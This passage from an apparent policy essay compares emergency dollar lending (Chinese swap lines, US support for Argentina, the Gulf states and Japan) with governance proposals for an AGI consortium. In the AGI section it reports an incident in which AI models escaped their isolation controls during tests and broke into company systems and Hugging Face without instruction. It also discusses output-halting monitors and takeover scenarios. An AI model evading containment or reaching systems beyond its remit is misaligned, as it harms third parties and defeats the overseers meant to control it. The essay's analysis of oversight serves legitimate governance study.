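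Almost all the money went to countries that already owed a lot to Chinese banks, mainly for projects under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Horn and colleagues compare this with the US Treasury's rescues in Latin America, which favoured countries in debt to American banks and charged similar rates. In both cases, the rescuer was partly saving its own lenders. China's alternative to the United States is not multilateral. China chooses the borrowers, sets the terms, and discloses less than the Fed or the US Treasury does.

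More recent figures suggest that China's swap lending has slowed. The amount countries owed on the swap lines peaked in 2023, according to the October 2026 update of the Council on Foreign Relations tracker. The People's Bank of China's *Status of Bilateral Local Currency Swap Agreements* reports that they owed 79.3 billion yuan, or roughly $11 billion, at the end of September 2025. Horváth (2026), in *Geopolitics of Central Bank Foreign Exchange Swap Line Networks*, puts China's total commitments at more than 4.5 trillion yuan, so borrowers were using less than 2 percent of the total. A few countries still depend heavily on the lines. Pakistan has drawn on its line every year since 2013, and took $4.3 billion in 2025.

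A country that receives yuan but needs dollars also has to find a way to use the yuan. Argentina got China's permission to sell its yuan for dollars, and in 2023 it avoided a default by paying the IMF directly in yuan. Sri Lanka could reportedly use its money from China freely only while its total reserves covered three months of imports, or about $4 billion. Its reserves fell below that level before it defaulted in April 2022, so the money became unavailable as the country was running out of reserves.

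### Could other central banks pool their dollars?

In March 2025, Reuters reported that some European central bankers were privately discussing whether they could still count on the Fed to lend them dollars. They thought a refusal very unlikely, but some Trump administration policies had shaken their trust in the US government. The economist Robert McCauley then proposed a backup, in an article republished by Asia Times. The fourteen central banks that had Fed swap lines in 2008 and 2020 could agree to lend one another their safe American assets. They held about $1.9 trillion of these at the end of 2021, about three times the most that central banks ever borrowed from the Fed at once.

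Central banks have lent one another dollars before. In 1964, several lent the Bank of England $3 billion to support the pound, and 41 percent of it came from dollars they already held. McCauley argues that if the Fed trusted the fourteen central banks it lent to, they should be able to trust one another.

The pool's assets are mostly bonds, but a bank facing a run needs cash the same day. The pool could borrow against its Treasuries through the Fed's FIMA facility, but if the Fed had refused swap lines, it might refuse this too. McCauley argues that the Fed would have to help anyway, because mass sales of Treasuries would strain the American bond market, as they did in March 2020. He is probably right, but this makes the plan less independent of the Fed than it sounds.

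Those holding the dollars might also need them when everyone else does. Japan would have to be one of the main lenders, but in 2020 it was the largest borrower from the Fed, at about $225 billion. McCauley accepts that a pool with a known limit would calm investors less than the Fed can, and defends it only as better than nothing.

### What happened when countries needed dollars quickly?

Korea in 2008 is the best test, because it had nearly every form of protection then available. It held more than $200 billion in reserves. Its partners in the Chiang Mai network had promised it $23.5 billion, although it could get only $4.7 billion of that without going to the IMF. Investors still pulled their money out, and the won and the stock market fell sharply. The Fed's $30 billion swap line had an immediate calming effect, according to Han. Korea arranged further swaps with Japan and China in December,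 after the American line was in place.

The Fed's swap line was much smaller than Korea's reserves, so its size alone cannot explain the effect. Investors could watch the reserves shrink each month, but the Fed could always enlarge its line.

Indonesia's experience is some evidence to the contrary. The Fed refused it a swap line in 2008, so it arranged swaps with Japan and China and got through the crisis without an IMF programme. But its banks were less exposed to the dollar shortage than Korea's, so its needs were easier to meet.

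In 2020 the regional funds again played almost no part. The Asian pool went unused, as did the pandemic credit lines set up by the euro area's rescue fund and a Latin American reserve fund, as AMRO notes. The Fed lent so freely that the regional funds never faced a real test, but none of them could have supplied dollars on the Fed's scale.

Europe has gone furthest in building its own system. After the Greek debt crisis, euro area governments set up a permanent rescue fund that can lend €500 billion. The ECB also planned, from the third quarter of 2026, to let nearly all foreign central banks borrow euros against euro-denominated assets. These arrangements help only with a shortage of euros. When European banks ran short of dollars again in the winter of 2011–12, their central banks went back to the Fed and borrowed more than $100 billion.

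## Has emergency lending become a reward for allies since 2025?

In October 2025 the US Treasury offered Argentina a $20 billion swap line. The Congressional Research Service counts this as the Treasury's first new lending arrangement with a foreign government since 2002. Several Gulf states asked for dollar lines in spring 2026, and in July 2026 the Treasury bought Japanese yen to slow the currency's fall. In each case, American officials talked about helping an ally. The Treasury used its Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF) for Argentina and Japan, and considered using it for the Gulf states.

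### Argentina before the election

Javier Milei became president of Argentina in December 2023 and cut spending enough to produce the first budget surplus in more than a decade. Inflation fell from a peak of more than 200 percent a year. To keep it down, his government slowed the peso's fall, and from April 2025 let the currency move only within a band. That month the IMF agreed to a four-year, $20 billion programme. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that Argentina used an initial $12 billion largely to offset foreign debt payments, and delayed buying reserves because that would have weakened the peso. Its net reserves fell about $4 billion short of the IMF's target, and it needed a waiver to receive its next payment.

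Milei's party then did much worse than expected in provincial elections. Investors doubted that his reforms would last, and the peso fell to the bottom of its band. The central bank sold more than $1.1 billion of foreign currency in three days to hold it there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Financial Support to Argentina* (2025). On 9 October, 17 days before national congressional elections, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the swap line on X.

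The Treasury also bought pesos itself, in both the ordinary currency market and the "blue chip swap" market, where people turn pesos into dollars by trading securities priced in both currencies. According to the New York Fed's *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations*, Argentina drew $2.5 billion from the line in October and repaid it in December. At the end of the year the ESF held no pesos.

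On 15 October Bessent said he was seeking another $20 billion from private investors, but by late November three American banks were considering only about $5 billion. Argentina borrowed about 6 percent of the $40 billion that officials had publicly mentioned.

President Trump appeared to make the support depend on the vote, saying he would not "waste our time" with Argentina if Milei lost. Milei's party beat some pollsters' expectations and became the largest group in the lower house, and markets rallied. Nobody knows how many votes, if any, the American money changed.

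The timing may have been innocent, since the elections had frightened investors. A lender could also reasonably care whether the reforms would survive. But the IMF's conditions concern policies that a government can promise to carry out, and an election result is not something it can promise. If the aim was to stop a run on the peso, Argentina would have needed the money even more after a defeat.

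### What the Treasury kept secret

The Treasury refused to publish its agreement with Argentina, citing national security. Elizabeth Warren and Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrats on the Senate's banking and foreign relations committees, complained that the administration had not briefed Congress either, even behind closed doors. In their letter, released by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025) on 17 December, they asked what reforms Argentina had promised, what protected the Treasury against a default, and how the peso purchases had been carried out. The Treasury had previously told the public that it sent ESF loan agreements to Congress within 60 days.

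So little has been published that even basic facts are uncertain. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Treasury gave Argentina $872 million of dollar support through transactions in SDRs, the IMF's reserve asset. But in the statement the senators quote, the Treasury says it sold SDRs to Argentina for $872 million. If so, Argentina paid dollars instead of receiving them, perhaps because it needed SDRs to pay the IMF.

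### Argentina compared with Mexico

Adjusted for inflation, Argentina's credit line was the second-largest from the US Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF) to a foreign government, after Mexico's in 1995. Each was worth up to $20 billion, but they otherwise had little in common.

| | Mexico, 1995 | Argentina, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from the United States | $13.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Fully repaid | January 1997 | December 2025 |
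| IMF | New $17.8 billion loan, arranged at the same time | $20 billion programme, already six months old |
| Exchange rate | Floating | Held within a band |
| Security for the loan | Oil export revenue | Undisclosed |
| Policy conditions | Tied to the IMF's programme | Undisclosed |
| Congress | Its leaders endorsed the loan, and its auditors examined it | No briefing by mid-December |
| Next national election | 1997 | 17 days after the announcement |

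The economic case was also weaker for Argentina than for Mexico. Clinton's advisers had expected a Mexican default to hurt the United States directly. The Congressional Research Service notes that Argentina's earlier crises have not generally spread to the United States or the world economy. Bessent called the success of Milei's reforms a matter of "systemic importance", but his argument was mostly strategic. He wanted a stable ally in the Western Hemisphere and worried about China-linked ports and other facilities in Argentina.

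The IMF also mattered less in 2025 than in 1995. In 1995 the United States could stop lending if Mexico departed from the policies the IMF had approved. In 2025 it lent to Argentina even though the government had recently missed an IMF target. Argentina's IMF programme also committed it to an eventual market exchange rate, while American dollars helped the government defend its exchange-rate band through the election.

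The line may only have given the programme more time. The programme was still running in May 2026, when IMF staff described the near-term risks as more balanced but still elevated. But outsiders cannot tell whether a failed IMF review would have stopped the American money. The United States supplied the money and set any conditions, and other IMF members had no vote on it. The United States therefore bypassed the IMF more completely in Argentina than in Mexico, although it actually lent much less.

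### The Gulf states ask for dollars

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had a stronger balance sheet than Argentina but had lost much of its dollar income. During the Iran war, Iran damaged the UAE's oil and gas facilities and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states export oil. In April 2026 the head of the UAE's central bank, Khaled Mohamed Balama, suggested a swap line to Treasury and Federal Reserve officials in Washington, Fortune (2026) reported on 19 April. On 22 April, Bessent told a Senate hearing that "many of our Gulf allies have requested swap lines".

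Most analysts thought the Gulf states were not yet short of dollars, according to Axios' *Why Gulf countries are seeking dollar help* (2026). They could still have run short in a longer war, and it makes sense to arrange a credit line before it is urgent. But the economist Brad Setser, a former Treasury official, found the UAE's request slightly strange given the wealth of its central bank and state investment funds (Middle East Eye). The UAE was also acting as a lender that month, agreeing on 8 April to a five-year swap line with Bahrain worth 20 billion dirhams (about $5.4 billion), according to the Central Bank of Bahrain's *CBB and CBUAE Sign BHD 2 billion BHD/AED Currency Swap Agreement* (2026).

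Bessent argued that swap lines keep dollar markets orderly and prevent countries from dumping American assets. That is a good economic reason, but the UAE could in theory raise dollars against its US Treasury securities through the Fed's FIMA facility, without a new swap line (The National, 2026).

The UAE's own arguments were more political. Its officials pointed out that the United States had started the war, and hinted that they might have to sell oil for Chinese yuan if dollars ran short (Fortune). The trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, denied that the UAE wanted a bailout and said it wanted to join an "elite group" of countries with American swap lines.

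Trump confirmed talks on a currency swap line with the UAE and mentioned Argentina's line as a possible model (MEED, *Trump confirms UAE currency swap talks*, 2026). But on 4 May, UAE minister Al Zeyoudi said the line was still "under discussion" (AFP, *UAE minister says swap line with US 'under discussion'*, 2026). No signed agreement with any Gulf state seems to have become public by early December 2026. The New York Fed (2026) reported that neither the Treasury nor the Fed intervened in currency markets between April and June, though this does not rule out an unused line.

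### Why it matters who lends

*What swap, Gulf?* (Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps, 2026) explains that although early reports described the Gulf plan as a central bank swap line, the administration was considering the ESF instead. The ESF is easier for a president to use because a Fed line needs the support of an independent committee.

The Treasury has far less to lend, however. In February 2026 the ESF held $23.5 billion of US Treasury securities, and Argentina's $20 billion line was still open. If Argentina had drawn all of it, only about $3.5 billion of those securities would have been left for the Gulf. So a large Treasury programme for allies would probably have needed dollars from the Fed anyway.

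Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break with the past* contrasts the Gulf plan with the swap lines of 2008, when Fed officials worried mainly about the American economy. Its claim that geopolitics was not an explicit part of their discussions is slightly overstated, since some committee members made openly diplomatic arguments. But those arguments helped the Fed choose among countries it already thought economically important. With the Gulf, the alliance was a larger part of the case for lending at all.

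The Fed may also become more willing to cooperate. Kevin Warsh, who became its chair in May, said at his confirmation hearing that the Fed should not be strictly independent in international finance.

### The yen and the unannounced sale of euros

In late July 2026 the yen fell to nearly 164 to the dollar, its weakest in about 40 years. Japanese import prices had risen almost 30 percent in the year to June, according to S&P Global's *Picture This* (2026). On 30 July Japan spent a record 7.98 trillion yen, or about $50 billion, supporting the currency. That day the press reported that the New York Fed had asked dealers for the current dollar-yen rate, which traders treat as a warning that a government may step in. The yen rose 2.3 percent (Dey, 2026, *US Treasury bought yen in July; Fed made no solo FX interventions*).

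The next day, the Treasury bought yen alongside Japan, its first purchase to support the currency since 1998. It paid with euros from the ESF. According to Il Foglio's *Trump is saving the yen. But with the euro* (2026), selling dollars would have weakened the dollar while American inflation was above target. HSBC's analysts called the choice "highly unusual" (Wealth Professional's *US sells euros to buy yen in rare joint move with Japan*).

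The European Central Bank (ECB) reportedly learned of the sale only after it was over. Warren, writing for the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats in August, cites a *Financial Times* report that this broke with decades of advance coordination among Western central banks. In 2011, by contrast, the whole G7 intervened in the yen together. In *Europe's Stake in the US Treasury's Yen Gamble* (2026), Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, a former member of the ECB's executive board, complained that Washington had bypassed the G7 and raised questions about European sovereignty.

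On 31 July, a photograph of what appeared to be Bessent's notepad suggested a purchase of $5 billion to $10 billion. The New York Fed did not disclose until 12 November that the Treasury had sold only about $500 million of euros to buy 79.4 billion yen (EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Sold Euros to Buy 79.4 Billion Yen on July 31* (2026)). Japan spent 5.55 trillion yen on 31 July and 15.4 trillion over three days, so the American purchase was equal to about half a percent of Japan's three-day total. The sale could hardly have harmed the euro, but Europeans had good reason to resent how they found out about it, as they did with the Mexican loan in 1995.

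The Treasury bought yen in the market, so Japan owes it nothing. The risk to taxpayers is that the yen falls further. Warren's letter also warns, mistakenly, that taxpayers would pay if Japan could not repay the Treasury.

The purchases did not help for long. By 3 August a dollar bought about 155 yen, but within two weeks the yen had lost half its gain. It briefly reached 152 in September and was back at about 158 by early November, according to Xinhua's *Japan's record single-day yen intervention revealed in official Q3 data* (2026). Investors could still earn much more interest on dollars. Setser (2026), in *Why the U.S. Intervened to Prop Up Japan's Yen*, argues that Japan mainly needed to raise its interest rates.

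Trump told reporters, "We're always there for Japan." But the United States also had selfish reasons to help. Setser points out that a weak yen drags down other Asian currencies, which makes it harder for American factories to compete. The Treasury also wanted to keep Japan from funding its intervention by selling US government debt, which could have raised American borrowing costs.

### Should the Fed lend more to Japan?

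Two days after the purchase, Bessent called on the Fed to raise the $60 billion limit on what each country can borrow through the FIMA facility. The next day, Japan's finance minister announced that Japan planned to use the facility (Katayama (2026), in *Statement by Ms. KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance, Japan*). Japan had just spent the equivalent of about $97 billion in three days of intervention, and the existing limit would have covered about three-fifths of that amount.

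The website Money, Banking and Financial Markets argues against a higher limit. The Fed creates new dollars for each FIMA loan, so Japan could enlarge the Fed's balance sheet whenever it decided to support the yen. The Fed designed the facility for widespread dollar shortages, but Japan had enough dollars and Treasuries and wanted to influence the yen's exchange rate.

Bessent can reply that the facility was originally meant, in part, to prevent sales of Treasuries, but in March 2020 the Treasury market was already under strain. If the Fed lends whenever a sale might raise the government's borrowing costs, it is helping the Treasury manage its debt.

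Federal Reserve data showed that Japan had not drawn on the facility for the July intervention. The Fed does not appear to have announced a higher limit by early December.

### Ally of the country or of the president?

Bessent defended the loan to Argentina before a House committee on 15 September 2026. When members described Milei as an ally of Trump, he replied that Argentina was an American ally. He said that Argentina had used only a small part of a fully guaranteed line and repaid it, and that the United States had made "tens of millions of dollars" (Diario Panorama's *Bessent defendió la asistencia financiera de EE.UU. a la Argentina* (2026)). That profit is plausible, since $2.5 billion lent at 6 percent a year, for example, would earn $25 million in two months. But the Treasury has not published the interest rate or the guarantee, so outsiders cannot judge whether the return was worth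 the risk.

Some people want the government to use swap lines more freely. Elaine Dezenski of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, calls them a foreign-policy lever that "costs almost nothing" and earns interest. In *This Economic Weapon Is Worth Congress's Attention*, Dezenski (2026) argues that Congress should loosen the rules and suggests that swap lines might have helped to break up OPEC, the oil exporters' group that the UAE has left. But a swap line is cheap only if the borrower repays, and lending for political reasons makes it tempting to overlook the risk of default. The OPEC example is also weak evidence, because the UAE does not seem to have received a line.

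Critics of the Argentine loan worried about interference in a foreign election and about investors in Argentine assets who stood to gain from the loan. They also objected to helping a country whose farmers compete with American soybean growers. Bernie Sanders contrasted the $20 billion with cuts to Americans' health care. That comparison exaggerates the cost, since Argentina borrowed only $2.5 billion and repaid it, but Congress could not have known this when the Treasury made its offer.

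The effect on trust in the dollar is harder to judge. The UAE's interest in an American line suggests that governments still want dollars in an emergency. But a country that expects help to depend on its relations with the White House has more reason to build reserves or arrange credit elsewhere. European central bankers were already discussing that risk in early 2025, before any of these three episodes, so the Argentine and yen episodes can at most have added to their doubts.

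### What Congress has proposed

In autumn 2025, Warren and other senators introduced the No Argentina Bailout Act, which would stop the Treasury from using the ESF to support Argentina's financial markets (Buenos Aires Herald's *US Congress report suggests legislation to limit bailouts like Argentina's*). Three House bills, H.R. 5984, 6050 and 6061, would redirect the money to domestic purposes. None of the four appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

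The Congressional Research Service has set out broader options. Congress could cap the fund, require congressional approval for large loans, or make the Treasury publish the terms. It could also require a briefing within a week of each new agreement, or shorten the time a loan can run without a presidential statement from six months to one or two. If Congress approves of what the Treasury has done, it could enlarge the fund.

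Time limits would do little in a case like Argentina's. The loan lasted about two months, well within the present limit, and even the stricter rules of 1996 and 1997 would not have required a vote on a loan that short. The announcement came less than three weeks before the election, and a promise of money can influence markets and voters before any loan begins. A duty to publish the terms immediately would have been more useful.

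### How far three cases go

Argentina is the clearest case of a reward. The economic risk to the United States was small, and the borrower was a political friend of Trump, who linked the help to an election. Japan is also an ally, but the United States had its own reasons to steady the yen and spent very little. The Gulf states were allies with a grievance about the war, yet they seem not to have received a line. One clear case out of three is too few to establish a policy. A better test would be whether the United States helps an unfriendly country with a strong economic case, but no such country is known to have asked.

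Politics also influenced the ESF long before 2025. The Treasury lent to Poland in December 1989, as Communist rule was ending, and opened a swap line for Mexico in March 1994, five months before a presidential election. It also used the fund to help Liberia in 2008 and Sudan in 2021 clear old debts to the IMF and the World Bank. In the Polish and Mexican cases, though, the IMF's backing mattered to the Treasury. The Treasury has not released the Argentine agreement, which may also depend on the IMF's support.

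## How far does the comparison with an AGI consortium hold?

No government has founded an AGI consortium yet, so any comparison with the IMF relies on proposals. These are mostly modelled on satellite networks, nuclear inspection and physics laboratories. Comparing a data centre to the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF), or early access to an AI model to a swap line, is therefore an inference from the financial record.

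### Who would vote, and who would have the chips

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban every training run outside it that used more than a set amount of computing power. Its researchers would work at one isolated site in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has strong relations with both the United States and China. The strongest member would then not be the host state, the country where most of the chips, staff and model weights sit. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.)

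MAGIC would have methods to abort a training run that showed signs of dangerous capabilities, but the paper contains no voting rule and does not name anyone who could order the halt. *Taking control* (2023), which includes a version of the same plan, would allow new work once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe and beneficial. The leaders could easily disagree with the experts or with each other.

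Other plans start from what the United States might accept. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, looks at the body that built the first global satellite network. Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent beyond the American share, so Washington had to win over at least some Europeans. If members still disagreed after 60 days, some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, needed only another 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan held that much between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. The rule is sensible for a deadlock over a satellite contract, but 60 days is far too long in an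 emergency.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), a work-in-progress note, adapts this model to AI. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands). The United States would get 52 percent of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders.

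Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. To guard against an American takeover, the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

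Halting a training run is not on the list of major decisions. By default the United States could order a halt alone, and it could also vote down a halt that every other member wanted. The project's safety policy, which members would adopt by a two-thirds vote, could set in advance the rules for halting, but the note doesn't discuss this.

The draft treaty in the appendix is weaker than the plan. It leaves out the kill switches, the split weights and the requirement for six founders to agree, so the only check left on major decisions is the two-thirds vote. Even that vote may not constrain the United States, because companies could buy equity but not vote. If companies bought all of the 23 percent on offer to newcomers and the project counted only the remaining votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent, which is more than two-thirds. This is probably an oversight in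 an unfinished note.

The United States may refuse to join a consortium it does not dominate. An online *lit review of some international organisations* reports that the International Seabed Authority, set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting. ITER, a fusion project that includes the United States, China and Russia, weights its votes but requires unanimity on many issues. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

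### Seconds, days and months

Financial emergencies look alike because a country is running out of dollars and somebody has to lend. A consortium could face at least three quite different kinds of emergency: a training run that becomes dangerous, a model that is stolen or escapes, and a discovery so powerful that members must decide whom to tell.

A dangerous training run could leave a consortium the least time to act. In November 2026 OpenAI described a system that stops its models' output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job in which a model produces output, including jobs used for training, and output stops even if the system fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, also relies on isolated test environments and close monitoring. On the IMF's emergency track, directors get at least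 48 hours to read the papers, which is about 5,000 times as long as 35 seconds. No board of governments could vote within 35 seconds, so the power to halt a run has to rest with people on site or with software.

But the 35 seconds start only once somebody has decided to stop, and informed people can disagree for weeks about whether to stop. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a risk report and argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The two companies were training different models, so both may have been right, but a consortium with one model would have to choose between pausing and continuing.

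When a model escapes, the host can disconnect its own machines but not everyone else's. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had told them to target (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). OpenAI could shut down its own models, but Hugging Face had to deal with the damage to its systems. Theft would be worse, because shutting down the original model would not stop a stolen copy. The host would need other governments' help to find the thief's servers, which could be in any country. The US Treasury had a similar problem in 1997, when it could not control the Japanese banks that had lent to Korea.

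The host government may also be reluctant to admit that its laboratory has lost control of a model, just as Korea's central bank hid how little of its reserves it could use. Even within one company, people don't always share this kind of news unprompted. When OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents in September 2026, it was also introducing a new process for reporting such incidents internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

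Deciding whom to warn can take weeks or months. Two companies with no consortium overseeing them recently made a discovery about internet security, and their case gives some idea of how such a decision might go.

### Who heard about the weak cryptography first?

In the second half of 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when", according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The companies have not published their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

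The US National Security Agency (NSA) made the first public announcement on 2 December. It said AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He told reporters that his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He would not name the algorithms, and said questions about the secrecy were "for NSA". The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment that the danger was serious but not imminent (The News International's *Britain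 says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026)).

Britain therefore depended on Washington for a warning about its own networks. Neither government has said publicly when the United States briefed Britain or which other countries the United States told. This dependence resembles the Federal Reserve's choice of swap partners in 2008, when US officials decided who got help and the governments they left out had nowhere to appeal.

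The companies had good reason not to publish their methods, since attackers could have used them before banks and governments had changed their systems. Everyone also received the most useful advice, which was to adopt the new public standards. But a country without a classified briefing can't tell which of its systems to fix first. A government that knows the methods might also be able to read other countries' messages until they switch. There is no public evidence that the United States has done this, but the host of any consortium would be tempted to if it heard first.

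People who knew the details also seem to have been in more of a hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadline for switching their systems to post-quantum protection from several years away to the first half of 2027, while Britain kept its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030. The comparison is rough because a technology company can change its systems more easily than a whole country, and about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

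There was time to consult more countries, since a board could have met several times while the companies and the US government were deciding what to disclose. The harder problem was that each extra government could leak the secret or use it. The IMF gave a similar reason for hiding its negotiators' instructions from its own directors. Forethought's plan would not settle such a case, because its list of major decisions covers deploying models and releasing weights but not sharing a warning.

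### Where the financial cases match

Several parts of the financial rescues have plausible counterparts in a consortium.

| In a financial crisis | In an AGI consortium | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars, which the Federal Reserve can create | Chips and weights on the host's territory | Good during an emergency, weaker over several years |
| The ESF, which a president can use without a new vote of Congress | The host's emergency powers over companies and data centres | Depends on the host's laws |
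| Swap lines for chosen central banks | Early access to a model for chosen members | Good for access over the internet, poor for copies of the weights |
| Announcing an IMF loan before the Board votes | Deploying a model before members vote | Good, though a deployment is harder to stop |

The match between the ESF and domestic emergency powers is the most speculative. The proposals don't examine what the host's law would let its government do to a data centre in its territory, though Forethought worries that the United States might seize the data centres after creating AGI, and suggests kill switches for that reason. A host government's lawyers might be as resourceful as those who approved the 1995 loan to Mexico, and the other members would probably have no standing to object in its courts.

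Swap lines are a closer match for access to a model. A host that runs the model on its own computers can let an ally use it over the internet, limit that use and cut it off, much as the Federal Reserve could approve or refuse each drawing by Brazil or Mexico. Anthropic and OpenAI already choose among users in this way by releasing some models to selected partners first, according to The Next Web. But an ally that has used a model to find holes in a rival's software cannot return that knowledge the way a central bank has to return the dollars.

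Informal control would probably carry over best. At the IMF, it came partly from the US director's private talks with staff. If an American company ran the main laboratory in the United States, US officials could talk to its staff every day. Directors from Canada or Japan might first hear of a problem when they received a paper to vote on.

### A loan ends, but a release may not

Even if Mexico had repaid none of its American loans, the Treasury's direct loss would have been limited. The potential loss from releasing a model's weights has no such limit, because anyone can copy them and no government can be sure of finding every copy. A warning is also irreversible, in that a government can't forget it.

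Halting is usually easier to reverse. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can resume from the last copy after a mistaken halt. A long halt could still be harmful if a rival outside the consortium kept going, or if hospitals and power companies had come to depend on the model.

Because a dangerous model could do far more harm than a needless delay, weak evidence of danger is enough to justify a halt, and the host should not deploy without strong evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, a needless delay would do 1 unit, and experts think there is a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous. The expected harm from continuing is 5 units (5 percent of 100), while halting would do at most 1 unit of harm, so the host should halt and should not deploy.

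The success of fast lending in 2020 is a fair argument for letting someone halt a model without waiting for a vote, but the financial record doesn't justify a host deploying a model without asking the other members.

A host could still claim that deployment was urgent. OpenAI argues that we are now in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help people fix software weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. If that is right, waiting for members to agree could leave hospitals and banks exposed to attack. But the host would be deciding for itself whether there was an emergency, while its companies stood to earn money from the deployment.

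Giving many members the power to halt also has a price. The Forethought plan gives the leaders of nine countries access to kill switches but doesn't explain whether one leader could use them alone. Suppose that one could, and that each country had a 1 percent chance in any month of stopping the project by mistake or to gain leverage. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one needless stop within a year would be

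1 − 0.99^(9 × 12) ≈ 66 percent

That might be acceptable if each stop lasted an hour, but hardly if restarting needed the consent of all nine.

A host could also bypass the other members by simply letting a training run continue when they wanted to stop it. Finance has no good parallel for this, because the United States bypassed other countries in 1995 and 2008 by acting. In Mexico, the government in trouble and the government with the money were different, so the lender could insist on conditions, but the host of a consortium might be both the source of the danger and the only member able to end it quickly.

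### Does the host need anyone else?

In 1995 Washington needed the IMF's money and its endorsement of Mexico's policies, which gave other countries some influence. The other members of an AGI consortium would also have influence, at least at first. Forethought notes that the United States depends on Taiwan's TSMC to make advanced chips and on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make them. Allies could threaten to withhold both, or to ban their citizens from working on American projects. The United States therefore depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites in the 1960s. But Forethought adds that this dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI.

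A host can't create chips the way the Federal Reserve creates dollars, so over several years it would need suppliers. But in a week-long emergency it would need only the chips already in its buildings, so a threat to stop future deliveries would come too late. Under the Forethought plan, the half of the computing power outside the United States would be better protection, if the other founders also had usable weights.

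When great powers bypassed multilateral institutions in financial crises, countries outside the rich core responded by building their own reserves. The AI proposals would largely forbid countries from building the AI equivalent. MAGIC would ban advanced AI outside the consortium, and Forethought's draft treaty would bar members from training a large model without the project's approval. Such bans could improve safety, since competing projects may take more risks. But they would also leave members more dependent on the host than Korea ever was on the Federal Reserve.

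Stone's bargain, in which weaker states tolerate an occasional override, works only if they can later enjoy the normal rules again or threaten to leave. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario, which it acknowledges is speculative, in which the first project to build superintelligence could quickly automate nearly all of the economy, disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from catching up. If that happened, a single override could be permanent, and members that had tolerated it in the hope of better treatment later would not get it.

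The same worry applies to temporary agreements. The United States accepted a 40 percent cap on its votes in Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, partly because it had already made the early choices it cared about most. Forethought's draft treaty would leave its interim rules in place for up to five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. If AI progress sped up as sharply as Forethought thinks possible, the most important decisions might all be made within those five years.

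How far the comparison holds depends partly on how long the leading project would stay ahead. If rivals caught up within months, the host would still need allies for chips, talent and protection against theft, and its bargain with them might survive a few overrides, as the bargain at the IMF has. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this kind of competition when they defended their search for weaknesses in cryptography: "American labs are not the only research labs". But the stronger the competition, the more often a host could argue that it had no time to consult anyone.

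## What rules could govern emergencies in an AGI consortium?

In a crisis, international organisations sometimes take powers that their members never formally gave them. In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) compares this to a national government's emergency powers. His essay *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations, adds that these organisations have no emergency constitutions. Their exceptional measures therefore tend to be informal and secretive, and powerful states can exploit them.

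Some emergency powers become permanent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council began to impose lasting legal duties on all states. It also put terror suspects on sanctions lists and gave them no access to a court. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers. The Council kept the power to impose duties, but had to soften the sanctions lists after campaigners, other governments and the EU's highest court objected. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that this was partly because the lists violated the rights of individuals, while the new duties intruded only on the sovereignty of states. If he is right, emergency powers in an AGI consortium would be hard to take back, because they would mostly override states.

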